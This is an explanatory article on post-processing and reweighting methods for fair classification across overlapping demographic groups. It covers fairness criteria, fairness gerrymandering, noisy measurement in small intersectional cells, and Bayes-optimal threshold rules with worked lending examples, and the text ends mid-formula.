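# Post-processing and reweighting methods for fair classification across overlapping groups

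## What fairness over overlapping groups means

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applicants to accept, employers to choose whom to interview, and hospitals to flag patients for treatment. Researchers who work on group fairness study whether a classifier treats people alike across groups defined by protected attributes such as sex, race or age. Most early work considered one attribute at a time, but each person has a sex, a race and an age, and so belongs to several overlapping groups.

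Post-processing and reweighting are two ways to repair a classifier that treats some overlapping groups worse than others. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs. Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others, so that training produces a different model. Neither method needs a new learning algorithm.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers, each labeled 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A model trained on these records gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates their probability of repaying. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.7, and approves everyone who scores above it. With a higher threshold, the lender makes fewer bad loans but also refuses more people who would have repaid.

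Two rates measure that trade-off. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters it approves. Here are hypothetical figures for 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay | 60 | 80 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 64 |
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Would default and get a loan | 4 | 2 |
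| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 52% | 66% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92% | 97% |

### Three criteria, and why they disagree

Whether this lender is fair depends on which row one reads. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the decision and g for a group. The criteria that matter most for post-processing and reweighting are these:

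- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | g) is the same for every group g.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g) is the same for every group g.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, g) is the same for every group g, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender in the table satisfies both exactly but misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points.

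If a share p of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in p, which here is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. This gap is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if approval is unrelated to repayment, as when the lender approves everyone.

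Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. It allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' actual outcome rates differ, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds.

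Both objections assume the label can be trusted, which is reasonable for loan repayment but less so for a label such as "the firm hired this person". *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained on historical records can inherit the disadvantage in them. Of the three criteria, only demographic parity does not use the label. It suits medicine badly, though, because clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness in men and women if the illness is more common in one sex, as the same paper notes.

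The last row of the table concerns another criterion, predictive parity, which requires a positive prediction to be equally reliable in every group. This criterion was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Grazioso and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, for the same reason that the lending table shows equal error rates but repayment rates of 92% and 97%.

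Grazioso and colleagues observe that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias, which leaves that choice to providers, standards bodies and courts interpreting non-discrimination law.

In practice, users set a tolerance α, the largest disparity they will accept, rather than require exact equality. They compare α with the violation, which is the classifier's actual disparity. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) measures the violation as the largest gap between any two groups, while *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) measures it as the largest gap between a group and the whole population. If every group is within α of the population, two groups can still differ by as much as 2α, so a tolerance of 0.05 under the second measure may correspond to 0.1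 under the first.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues use it to mean equal true positive rates. The preprint by Yang and colleagues has a misprint in its demographic parity constraint. Let Cij be the share of people with label i and prediction j, where 1 is positive. The rate of positive predictions is then C01 + C11, but the preprint prints C00 + C11, which is accuracy. Yang and colleagues use C01 + C11 to measure the violation in their experiments, so the misprint does not affect their results.

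### Which groups to compare

Every criterion above refers to "every group g", so what it requires depends on which groups are chosen. Yang and colleagues distinguish three families of groups, which they illustrate with sex, age and race, each reduced to two values.

Single-attribute groups, which Yang and colleagues call independent groups, are defined by one attribute. If the attributes are sex, age and race, these groups are women, men, old people, young people, Black people and white people. Intersectional groups, such as old Black women, are defined by every attribute, so they do not overlap. Gerrymandering groups are defined by any subset of the attributes. They include the other two kinds, as well as groups such as old women of either race.

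With M binary attributes, there are 2M single-attribute groups, two for each attribute. There are 2^M cells, because a cell fixes every attribute at one of its two values. There are 3^M gerrymandering groups, because each attribute can be fixed at either value or left open. This last count includes the whole population, which is the group with every attribute left open.

| Family | M attributes | M = 3 | M = 10 | Groups per person, M = 10 |
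| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-attribute | 2M | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Intersectional | 2^M | 8 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Gerrymandering | 3^M | 27 | 59,049 | 1,024 |

The number of groups grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 11 single-attribute groups, 40 cells and 90 gerrymandering groups.

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes the gerrymandering groups as the union of the other two families. This is correct for two attributes, but for three binary attributes it leaves out the twelve groups that fix exactly two of them.

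Gohar and Cheng trace the idea that the cells deserve attention of their own to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose 1989 work on intersectionality argued that Black women experience discrimination differently from women in general and from Black people in general. They also cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that programs for classifying gender from photographs had larger accuracy disparities for Black women than comparisons by sex or race alone revealed.

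### Equal by sex, equal by race, and nothing for half the cells

Kearns and colleagues give the standard example of how checking one attribute at a time can miss unfairness to overlapping groups. Sex and race are independent and evenly split, so each of the four combinations holds a quarter of the population. A classifier gives a positive prediction only to Black men and white women.

| | Black | White | Both races |
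| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women receive positive predictions at the same 50% rate, as do Black and white people, but no Black women or white men receive one. If the true labels are also evenly split and unrelated to sex and race, the true and false positive rates show the same pattern, so this classifier would also pass a check of equalized odds by sex and by race. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. It can happen unintentionally, and they report similar violations when using standard learning methods on real datasets.

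The example is extreme, but parity on single attributes generally leaves cell rates free to differ. With four equal-sized cells, parity by sex and by race requires only that the two cells on each diagonal of the table have the same rate, and the rates on the two diagonals can differ by any amount. With ten binary attributes, single-attribute parity imposes ten equations on 1,024 cell rates, which leaves nearly all of them free to vary.

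Worse, optimizing for accuracy can exploit that freedom. Yang and colleagues give the example of a population with three independent binary attributes, each held by half the people. Half the people have a positive label, and each attribute is more common among them (60%) than among the rest (40%). These differences compound, so 86.4% of the people with all three attributes have a positive label, compared with 25.6% of those with none.

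If the features reveal everyone's true label, the most accurate predictor under demographic parity across all eight cells gives each cell positive predictions at a rate of 38.4%, with an error of 14.8%. If parity must hold only for single attributes, the error falls to 10%. The optimal predictor then leaves the six mixed cells at their true rates and changes only the other two, so people with all three attributes receive positive predictions at a rate of 46.4% and people with none at 65.6%. The cell with the most positive labels now receives positive predictions at a lower rate than the cell with the fewest, even though the rate is 50% both for people with each attribute and for people without it.

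### Why equality on the cells carries upward

In the other direction there is a guarantee, and it needs nothing beyond averaging. Women consist of young women and old women, so the approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates in those two cells. In general, for any group g made up of cells a,

P(Ŷ = 1 | g) = Σ P(a | g) × P(Ŷ = 1 | a),

where the sum runs over the cells in g and the weights P(a | g) add up to one. If every cell has the same rate, every such average equals that rate. If every cell lies within α of the population rate, so does every average. For equal opportunity the argument is the same except that everything is conditional on Y = 1: the weight of a cell becomes its share of the group's positive labels. Equalized odds needs the argument once for each label.

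Yang and colleagues prove a more general version that holds for any violation measure whose value at an average never exceeds its largest value at the points averaged. Their result assumes that group membership depends only on the protected attributes. If renting is not one of those attributes, women who rent their homes are not a union of cells, so equality across the cells does not guarantee equality for them.

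Requiring equality on all 59,049 gerrymandering groups is therefore no stricter than requiring it on the 1,024 cells, as long as each group's gap is unweighted. The usual reason for not always enforcing equality on the cells, given in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), is that the number of cells grows exponentially while each holds few people, and rates from a handful of people are mostly noise. Kearns and colleagues respond to the noise by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that tiny groups count for little.

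Weighting each gap by group size breaks the averaging argument. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four cells of ten people each. Two cells share one value of an attribute and have a positive rate of 0.9; the other two have a rate of 0.1. The overall rate is 0.5, so each cell is off by 0.4, and its weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The two halves defined by the attribute are also off by 0.4, but each has a weighted gap of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice that of any cell. Anyone who uses size-weighted gaps therefore has to check the larger groups as well.

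### Where to step in, and what the classifier may see

Textbooks group remedies for unfairness by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective, and post-processing changes the predictions of a finished model. Post-processing takes the least computation and works with any model, so it suits cases where retraining is too expensive or where the user rents access to a model they cannot retrain.

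Reweighting can be part of either pre-processing or in-processing. Xian and Zhao class a single reweighting of the data before training as pre-processing, and add that cleaning up the data does not in general guarantee a fair model. They class reductions as in-processing. These methods treat fair classification as a game and return a random mixture of classifiers. In the common version, each round trains a classifier on the same examples with new weights, chosen in response to the disparities so far. Each round uses an ordinary learner, so for someone whose training routine accepts weights, the two kinds of reweighting differ mainly in how many times the routine has to run.

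The other practical distinction is between attribute-aware classifiers, which have access to the protected attributes at prediction time, and attribute-blind classifiers, which don't. With an attribute-aware classifier, a lender could approve women with scores above 0.65 and men with scores above 0.7. Hardt and colleagues derive this kind of rule from an existing score.

Leaving the attributes out does not by itself make a classifier fair, because other features often encode them. A model can therefore treat two groups very differently without receiving the attribute that separates them. Attribute-blind methods use the same correlations to train a group predictor, a second model that estimates from the other features how likely a person is to belong to each group. They then adjust the decision according to those probabilities.

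Under equal opportunity, even a classifier that has every attribute must estimate group membership, because the criterion compares people whose true label is positive. A lender, for example, doesn't know when someone applies whether they will repay. Xian and Zhao therefore treat "women who would repay" as a group whose membership a model must predict, even in the attribute-aware setting. Attribute-blind prediction still requires a sample that records the attributes, both to train the group predictor and to measure the fairness violation directly.

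## Measuring disparities when the overlaps are small

Post-processing and reweighting both start from measured gaps between groups. A lender that wants equal approval rates has to estimate each group's rate from a sample before adjusting thresholds or training weights. If a gap is only sampling error, the adjustment creates a real disparity.

### Twenty-five people per cell

Suppose a lender approves 20% of applicants in every intersectional cell, and an auditor has records of 25 people from each. A rate estimated from n people has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. In this example the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/25) = 0.08, so a measured rate of 12% or 28% in any one cell could easily arise by chance.

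The violation is the largest gap across all cells, and ten binary attributes make 1,024 cells. In about four samples out of five, at least one cell will have 12 or more approvals out of 25, a rate of at least 48%. About four cells will have no approvals. The auditor will therefore typically measure a violation of 0.28 even if the lender approves applicants in every cell at the same underlying rate of 20%.

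Suppose the lender responds by randomly withdrawing 7 of every 12 approvals in the 48% cell. The cell's approval rate in the sample falls to 20%. But its true rate was already 20%, so the lender will approve only about 8% of the cell's future applicants. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this kind of mistake fairness overfitting.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 people per cell, or 1.6 million in all. Measuring equal opportunity takes even more data, because it uses only people with a positive label. If a fifth of the people in a cell would repay, only five of 25 records are usable.

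Real datasets also spread people unevenly across groups. Many fairness experiments use Adult, a set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict who earns over $50,000. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) note in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that some of Adult's race-by-sex groups have fewer than 50 members, and that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have only one.

Lum and colleagues also show that the usual summaries of disparity are too high on average, because errors in either direction look like gaps. For the variance of the group rates, they show that the expected excess is exactly the average squared standard error. In the lending example, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0064. They propose subtracting an estimate of the excess.

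Confidence intervals are often computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the original sample and so adds a second round of noise that also needs correcting. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero when the noise was subtracted once or not at all, but contained it 99.7% of the time when both rounds were subtracted. On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero. The corrected variance measures how much groups differ overall but doesn't identify which group fares badly, so a lender cannot use it alone to decide which threshold to move.

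### Weighting, smoothing and ratios

With P(g) as the group's share of the population, the size-weighted gap that Kearns and colleagues use is

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1)|.

If the whole sample has n people, the standard error of a group's rate is √(p(1 − p)/(n P(g))). Multiplying by P(g) gives √(P(g) p(1 − p)/n), so the smallest groups have the smallest errors. In the lending example, this reduces the spurious gap from 0.28 to 0.0003.

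Weighting by group size shrinks real gaps by the same factor. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a majority receives positive predictions 80% of the time and a minority receives them 10% of the time. If the minority is half the population, its weighted gap is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the weighted gap is 0.007, although its members are treated just as badly.

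Smoothing keeps every group at full weight but adds imaginary people to it. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, estimate a cell's rate as

(N₁ + a)/(N + a + b),

where N₁ of the cell's N people have a positive outcome, and a and b are the numbers of imaginary positives and negatives. In Bayesian terms, a and b describe a prior belief about the rate. With a = 20 and b = 80, the cell with 12 approvals out of 25 gets an estimate of 26%, and a cell with none gets 16%. Both are much closer to the truth, because the prior happened to be right. But a cell where the lender really does refuse everyone would also get 16%. Morina and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate, whatever the prior. They warn that a and b are hard to choose, since large values bias the estimate and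 small ones leave the noise in place.

Foulds and colleagues smooth the rates with a symmetric Dirichlet prior, which adds the same number of imaginary people to every outcome. With two outcomes, this pulls each rate towards 50%, and the pull is strongest in small cells. For example, adding one person per outcome raises the estimate for a cell with 1 approval out of 5 from 20% to 29%, but leaves a cell with 100 approvals out of 500 at about 20%. The smoothing has created a gap between two cells with equal raw rates.

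Foulds and colleagues designed their smoothing for a ratio measure called differential fairness. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every pair of cells s and t and each outcome y,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s)/P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε.

Perfect equality gives ε = 0. The measure generalises the 80% rule in US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of four-fifths corresponds to ε = 0.223. ε does not depend on group size, so in the example with rates of 80% and 10%, it is ln 8, or 2.08, however small the minority. A bound on ε for the cells also holds for all larger groups made from them, by the same averaging argument as for unweighted gaps.

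Ratios do not show the absolute size of a gap. Rates of 1% and 2% give ε = 0.69, and so do rates of 30% and 60%. Ratios are also very sensitive to noise when rates are low. In the lending example, the cells with no approvals make ε infinite. Adding one imaginary person per outcome makes the largest ratio finite, but it is still about 13, even though the lender's true ratio is 1.

To stabilise the estimate further, Foulds and colleagues suggest adding up predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions, but this can hide large disparities in the decisions. When they trained a classifier on Adult to keep ε low, its largest ratio between cells was about 1.5 by predicted probabilities but about 5 by actual decisions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* explains that the two measures can differ when one group's scores lie just above the threshold and another's just below, because their average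 scores nearly match but their decisions are opposite.

### Leaving out the smallest groups

An auditor can also ignore every group below a minimum size. Lum and colleagues object that this excludes people who are already marginalised. Ignoring small cells also breaks the guarantee that equal rates across cells mean equal rates across the larger groups they make up, because the ignored cells still affect the larger groups' rates.

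Kim and colleagues address the second problem with their doubly-regressing approach (ICLR 2026). They keep each cell that holds more than a chosen share γ of the sample, then add all groups defined by one or two attributes. An old Black woman whose own cell is too small still counts among women, old people and Black women.

The reason for setting a minimum group size is a bound on the error in the measured violation. If N is the number of groups on the list and m is the size of the smallest one, the error is at most of the order of √((log N)/m), apart from a term that depends on the total sample. (For a group that covers more than half the sample, the number of people outside it is used as its size.) Going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises this bound by about 41%, and so does halving the smallest group. The list can therefore be long, provided that none of its groups is very small.

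To enforce fairness on the list, Kim and colleagues compare the whole distribution of scores inside each group with the distribution outside it. The usual way to do this is to train a second model, a discriminator, to detect group membership from the scores. Training a separate discriminator for each group would take a lot of computation, so they train one that predicts a weighted combination of all the memberships. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator and the weights to make membership as detectable as possible, and adjusting the classifier to make accurate predictions while hiding membership. Because all the weight can go on one group, the combined measure is never smaller than the worst single group's gap. The method changes the training objective, so it is neither post-processing nor reweighting, but an auditor could use its rule for choosing groups with either.

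Kim and colleagues tested it on four datasets. "Sparse" here means at most 1% of the sample.

| Dataset | Attributes | Possible cells | Cells with data | Sparse cells | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60,420 |
| CivilComments | 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 | 3,365 |
| Adult | 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 48,842 |
| Communities | 18 | 262,144 | 1,180 | 1,175 | 1,994 |

They compared it with a penalty on single-attribute gaps and with Kearns and colleagues' training algorithm, which reduces the worst size-weighted gap. On Adult and Dutch, all three methods gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. On Communities, where each record describes a community rather than a person, the new method beat the penalty on both cells and single attributes, and beat the Kearns algorithm on single attributes.

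The Communities result is weak evidence about the smallest cells. Kim and colleagues chose γ = 0.001, which admits cells of two records, far too few for the error bound to be meaningful. When they scored the methods, they also weighted each cell's gap by the cell's size, so most cells could hardly affect the result. They acknowledge that small cells get no guarantee even when γ is low, and they recommend a moderate γ.

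### Turning many gaps into one number

Even with perfect estimates, an auditor who wants a single score has to combine the gaps. Most work on overlapping groups takes the largest gap. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) break the choice into steps in *Beyond Base Metric*. The auditor compares groups with each other or with the average, optionally weights the gaps, and then combines them, for example by taking the maximum, the sum or the share above a threshold.

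The table shows four such rules applied to two hypothetical classifiers modelled on patterns that Monnier and colleagues describe. The headings give each classifier's true positive rates for its four groups.

| Rule | 10%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 10%, 40%, 60%, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest gap between two groups | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of gaps over all pairs | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.1 apart | 50% | 100% |
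| Share of pairs more than 0.6 apart | 50% | 17% |

The largest gap does not show which of the two classifiers is fairer. If small gaps count, the first looks fairer; otherwise, the second does.

Monnier and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on the Adult dataset. They trained seven standard models and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one rule. One, a support vector classifier, was the fairest by largest pairwise gap and the least fair by every threshold rule they tried. Some of this may be noise, since they estimated the rates by simple counting and some of the groups are small.

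In their other experiment, Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of group rates and ranked them under different rules. Noise cannot explain the differences between these rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups, but from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight, so the choice of rule tends to matter more as the number of attributes grows. They do not think any one rule is right everywhere. For criminal risk scores, they suggest counting large gaps, because the worst outcome is that one group bears a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment. For broad income inequality, they suggest the sum.

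### Who bears the burden of proof

Some researchers prefer testing for a gap to estimating it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which forms part of that thesis, uses a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds a score from confidence intervals. Each gap contributes the distance between its interval and zero, or nothing if the interval includes zero.

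These methods avoid most false alarms, but they can miss extreme mistreatment. If the true approval rate is 20%, a cell of 25 people has a 0.4% chance of receiving no approvals. In a single test, that would be strong evidence of unfairness. Among 1,024 such cells, about four will receive no approvals by chance, so an auditor who allows for the number of tests cannot flag any of them, even if the lender refuses everyone in one of those cells as a matter of policy.

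When the data cannot settle the question, the verdict depends on the starting assumption. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, set out two tests of whether a model is accurate enough for every group. An optimist presumes that it is until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist presumes that it is not. Both use the interval

m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n),

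where m is the measured accuracy for a group of n people. The model fails the optimist's test if any group's upper limit is below the required standard, and passes the pessimist's only if every group's lower limit is above it. If a model is right for 20 people out of 25, the interval runs from 67% to 93%, so at a standard of 70% the optimist passes it and the pessimist does not.

The optimist's test is much more lenient towards models that fail small groups. With a standard of 70%, a measured accuracy of 67% is enough to fail a model on a group of 1,000, but on a group of 25 the accuracy has to fall to 52%. Himmelreich and colleagues concede that this test could reward an organisation for not collecting data, although scores tended to rise as they added data on the benchmark datasets they tried. Both tests also replace equality with a minimum standard, so a model with a true accuracy of 99%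 for one group and 71% for another can pass a 70% standard, given enough data.

### Which groups should count

Combining attributes quickly produces more groups than any audit can cover. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 cells for a plausible European audit with three binary attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before including age. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) treats this growth as an objection to group fairness itself and calls for narrowly tailored definitions. Its example of a survey with six religions, seven races and twenty countries of origin gives 840 combinations.

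Kim and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that only groups large enough to measure should count, because fairness in a sample of three people does not guarantee fairness for the next three. Weighting groups by size applies the same idea less strictly. It can also be defended on the moral ground that every person should count equally, so that a gap of 10 percentage points for 1,000 people matters as much as a gap of 100 points for 100 people. Foulds and colleagues grant that a utilitarian might accept this, but reply that small minorities often face the most discrimination and that such a measure neglects them by design.

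Himmelreich and colleagues turn this reply into a requirement they call minimal justice, under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others. Size weighting fails this requirement because, at a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. Even a gap of 100 percentage points is within the limit. They raise a similar objection to a definition by Molina and Loiseau, which limits how many people face serious discrimination but not how severe it is for them.

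They also point out that disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group can be small in the sample and large in the population. Suppose an organisation's model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the records, which gives a weighted gap of 0.007. If the organisation collects more records until the group makes up 20%, and both accuracy figures stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. (The paper misprints this as 0.014.) The organisation would look less fair because it gathered the data it needs to treat the group better. Himmelreich and colleagues do not conclude that organisations should always gather more data, since people may have good reasons to keep their ethnicity or sexual orientation private.

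## The most accurate fair rule when groups overlap

Suppose a lender has unlimited data, knows every applicant's true probability of repaying, and must turn those probabilities into decisions. The Bayes-optimal fair classifier makes these decisions as accurately as possible while keeping every group's disparity within the tolerance. No real lender can use it, because nobody knows the true probabilities, but post-processing methods can imitate its form. For demographic parity, the lender compares each applicant's probability with a threshold, found by adding up one adjustment per group.

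### From a fairness constraint to a cost per approval

η(x) is the true probability that a person with features x has a positive label, and f(x) is the probability that the classifier predicts 1 for that person. Usually f(x) is 0 or 1, but the derivation also allows values in between.

A negative prediction is wrong with probability η(x), and a positive one with probability 1 − η(x). Switching from negative to positive therefore changes the chance of a mistake by 1 − 2η(x), and the overall error is

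error = E[η(x)] + E[f(x) × (1 − 2η(x))].

The classifier cannot affect the first term. It minimises the second by predicting 1 whenever 1 − 2η(x) is negative, that is, when η(x) is above 1/2.

To bring in demographic parity, add to the error a term

λ_g × (P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1))

for each group g. The multiplier λ_g is a number that makes positive predictions in the group more expensive if it is above zero and cheaper if it is below. Let π_g be the group's share of the population, and let 1[x in g] equal 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The group's rate of positive predictions is then E[f(x) × 1[x in g]]/π_g, so the added terms sum to E[f(x) × c(x)], where

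c(x) = Σ_g λ_g × (1[x in g]/π_g − 1).

Predicting 1 for a person now costs 1 − 2η(x) + c(x). Each person's cost is separate from everyone else's, so the classifier can minimise the total by predicting 1 exactly when this cost is negative:

η(x) > (1 + c(x))/2.

With the right multipliers, the threshold rule is at least as accurate as any other classifier within the tolerance. These multipliers λ_g are positive only for groups that end up exactly α above the population rate, negative only for groups exactly α below it, and zero for groups strictly inside the tolerance. The fairness terms then add up to α × Σ|λ_g|, the maximum for any classifier within the tolerance. Since the threshold rule minimizes the sum of error and fairness terms, any other classifier within the tolerance must have at least as much error.

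The lender still has to estimate the multipliers from data. It can also apply them during training, as weights on the examples.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the same kind of rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that describes the statistical test that detects the most real effects for a given rate of false alarms. Fair classification has the same structure, because it seeks the most accuracy for a given level of disparity. In both problems the best rule is to say yes when the gain exceeds a fixed multiple of the amount that yes adds to false alarms or disparity.

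### Four thresholds from two numbers

Suppose women are half of a lender's applicants and people over 60 are a fifth. The unadjusted model approves too few of both, and the multipliers that correct this are −0.04 for women and −0.02 for over-60s. Approving a woman then carries a penalty of −0.04 × (1/0.5 − 1) = −0.04, and approving a man carries a penalty of −0.04 × (0 − 1) = +0.04. For age, the penalties are −0.02 × (1/0.2 − 1) = −0.08 for over-60s and +0.02 for everyone else.

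| | Cost from sex | Cost from age | Total c | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older women | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| Younger women | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Older men | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Younger men | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.06 | 0.53 |

Each applicant's threshold adjustment is the sum of the adjustments for the groups they belong to. Women's thresholds are 0.04 lower than men's in either age group, and older people's are 0.05 lower than younger people's for either sex. The average threshold over all applicants stays at 0.5, regardless of how sex and age are correlated, because 1[x in g]/π_g averages 1 over the population for each group g.

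Age moves the threshold more than sex does, even though its multiplier is half as large, because the formula divides by the group's share. To raise the approval rate of over-60s by one percentage point, the lender has to change its decision for 0.2% of all applicants. For women it would be 0.5%. Since a correction to a small group affects fewer people, the lender can afford to depart further from the most accurate decision for each of them. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, give the formula for a single attribute with two values: the thresholds are 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and 1/2 − t/(2p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares and t is one number to be found. (A corollary in their 2024 paper drops the 2 from the denominators, but the theorem behind it is correct.)

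Because the adjustments add, ten multipliers can set the thresholds for all 1,024 cells formed by ten binary attributes. Each binary attribute needs only one multiplier because, for example, the gap for women determines the gap for men. With two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories, eight multipliers (one for sex, three for age and four for race) set 40 thresholds.

However, these few multipliers cannot target a single cell. If the most accurate classifier is the one in the fairness gerrymandering example, its gaps by sex and by race are already zero, so every multiplier is zero and the optimal rule is that same classifier. To protect a cell, the lender has to list it as a group with its own multiplier. If older women are 10% of applicants, adding a multiplier of −0.01 for them lowers their threshold by 0.045, to 0.395, and raises everyone else's by 0.005.

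### The 2020 theorem

Yang, Cisse and Koyejo proved a more general result for overlapping groups. It covers any number of classes and any measure of error or disparity that is linear in the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true label receives each prediction. They assume that group membership depends only on the protected attributes, that some classifier satisfies the constraints, and that the true probabilities are continuously distributed, meaning no positive share of the population has exactly the same probability.

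Under these assumptions, the Bayes-optimal fair classifier is

h*(x) = β_a × h₁(x) + (1 − β_a) × h₂(x),

where a is the person's cell. Both h₁ and h₂ are weighted classifiers, which pick the class with the lowest expected cost according to a table of costs for that cell. With two classes, this normally amounts to a threshold. The number β_a is the probability of using h₁ rather than h₂.

The proof is geometric. For two classes, the pairs of false positive and true positive rates that classifiers can achieve within one cell form a region in the plane. The region is convex because the lender can achieve any point on the line between two achievable points by choosing at random between their classifiers. The points on its boundary come from weighted classifiers. Any line through a point inside the region meets the boundary twice, so any such point can be achieved by mixing two weighted classifiers.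 Because larger groups' rates are averages of cell rates, the optimal classifier works cell by cell even when the constraints apply only to the larger groups.

The theorem alone would allow each cell's costs to be unrelated to those of other cells. The additive pattern comes from a second formula in the same paper, which calculates the costs. In it, each group adds its multiplier, divided by its share, to the costs of every cell it contains. Demographic parity with continuous probabilities doesn't require the mixture, because a small change in a cell's threshold changes its approval rate only slightly.

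### When the lender cannot see the groups

An attribute-blind classifier has to treat everyone with the same x alike. The share of approvals that go to women then depends on sex only through P(woman | x), the probability that a person with features x is a woman. In the formula for c(x), this probability replaces the indicator:

c(x) = Σ_g λ_g × (P(g | x)/π_g − 1).

If an applicant's features indicate a 90% chance of being a woman and a 50% chance of being over 60, then with the same multipliers as before, c is −0.04 × (0.9/0.5 − 1) − 0.02 × (0.5/0.2 − 1) = −0.062, and the threshold is 0.469. This is the average of the four thresholds in the table, weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to each cell. The lender needs only the chance of being a woman and the chance of being over 60 to calculate it, not the four cell probabilities, even if sex and age are correlated.

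A man with these features also faces the threshold of 0.469, although an attribute-aware lender would hold him to at least 0.48. A young woman whose features suggest only a 10% chance of being a woman and no chance of being over 60 faces 0.526 instead of 0.49. The blind rule can equalise the groups' approval rates, but it adjusts the threshold for people who resemble a group's members, whether or not they belong to it. If the features contain no information about membership, P(g | x) equals π_g for everyone and the adjustment disappears. It isn't needed then, because every group already has the same approval rate.

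Xian and Zhao put the attribute-aware and attribute-blind settings into one formula. Their optimal classifier predicts the class y with the smallest value of

r(x, y) + Σ_k g(x, k) × w(y, k).

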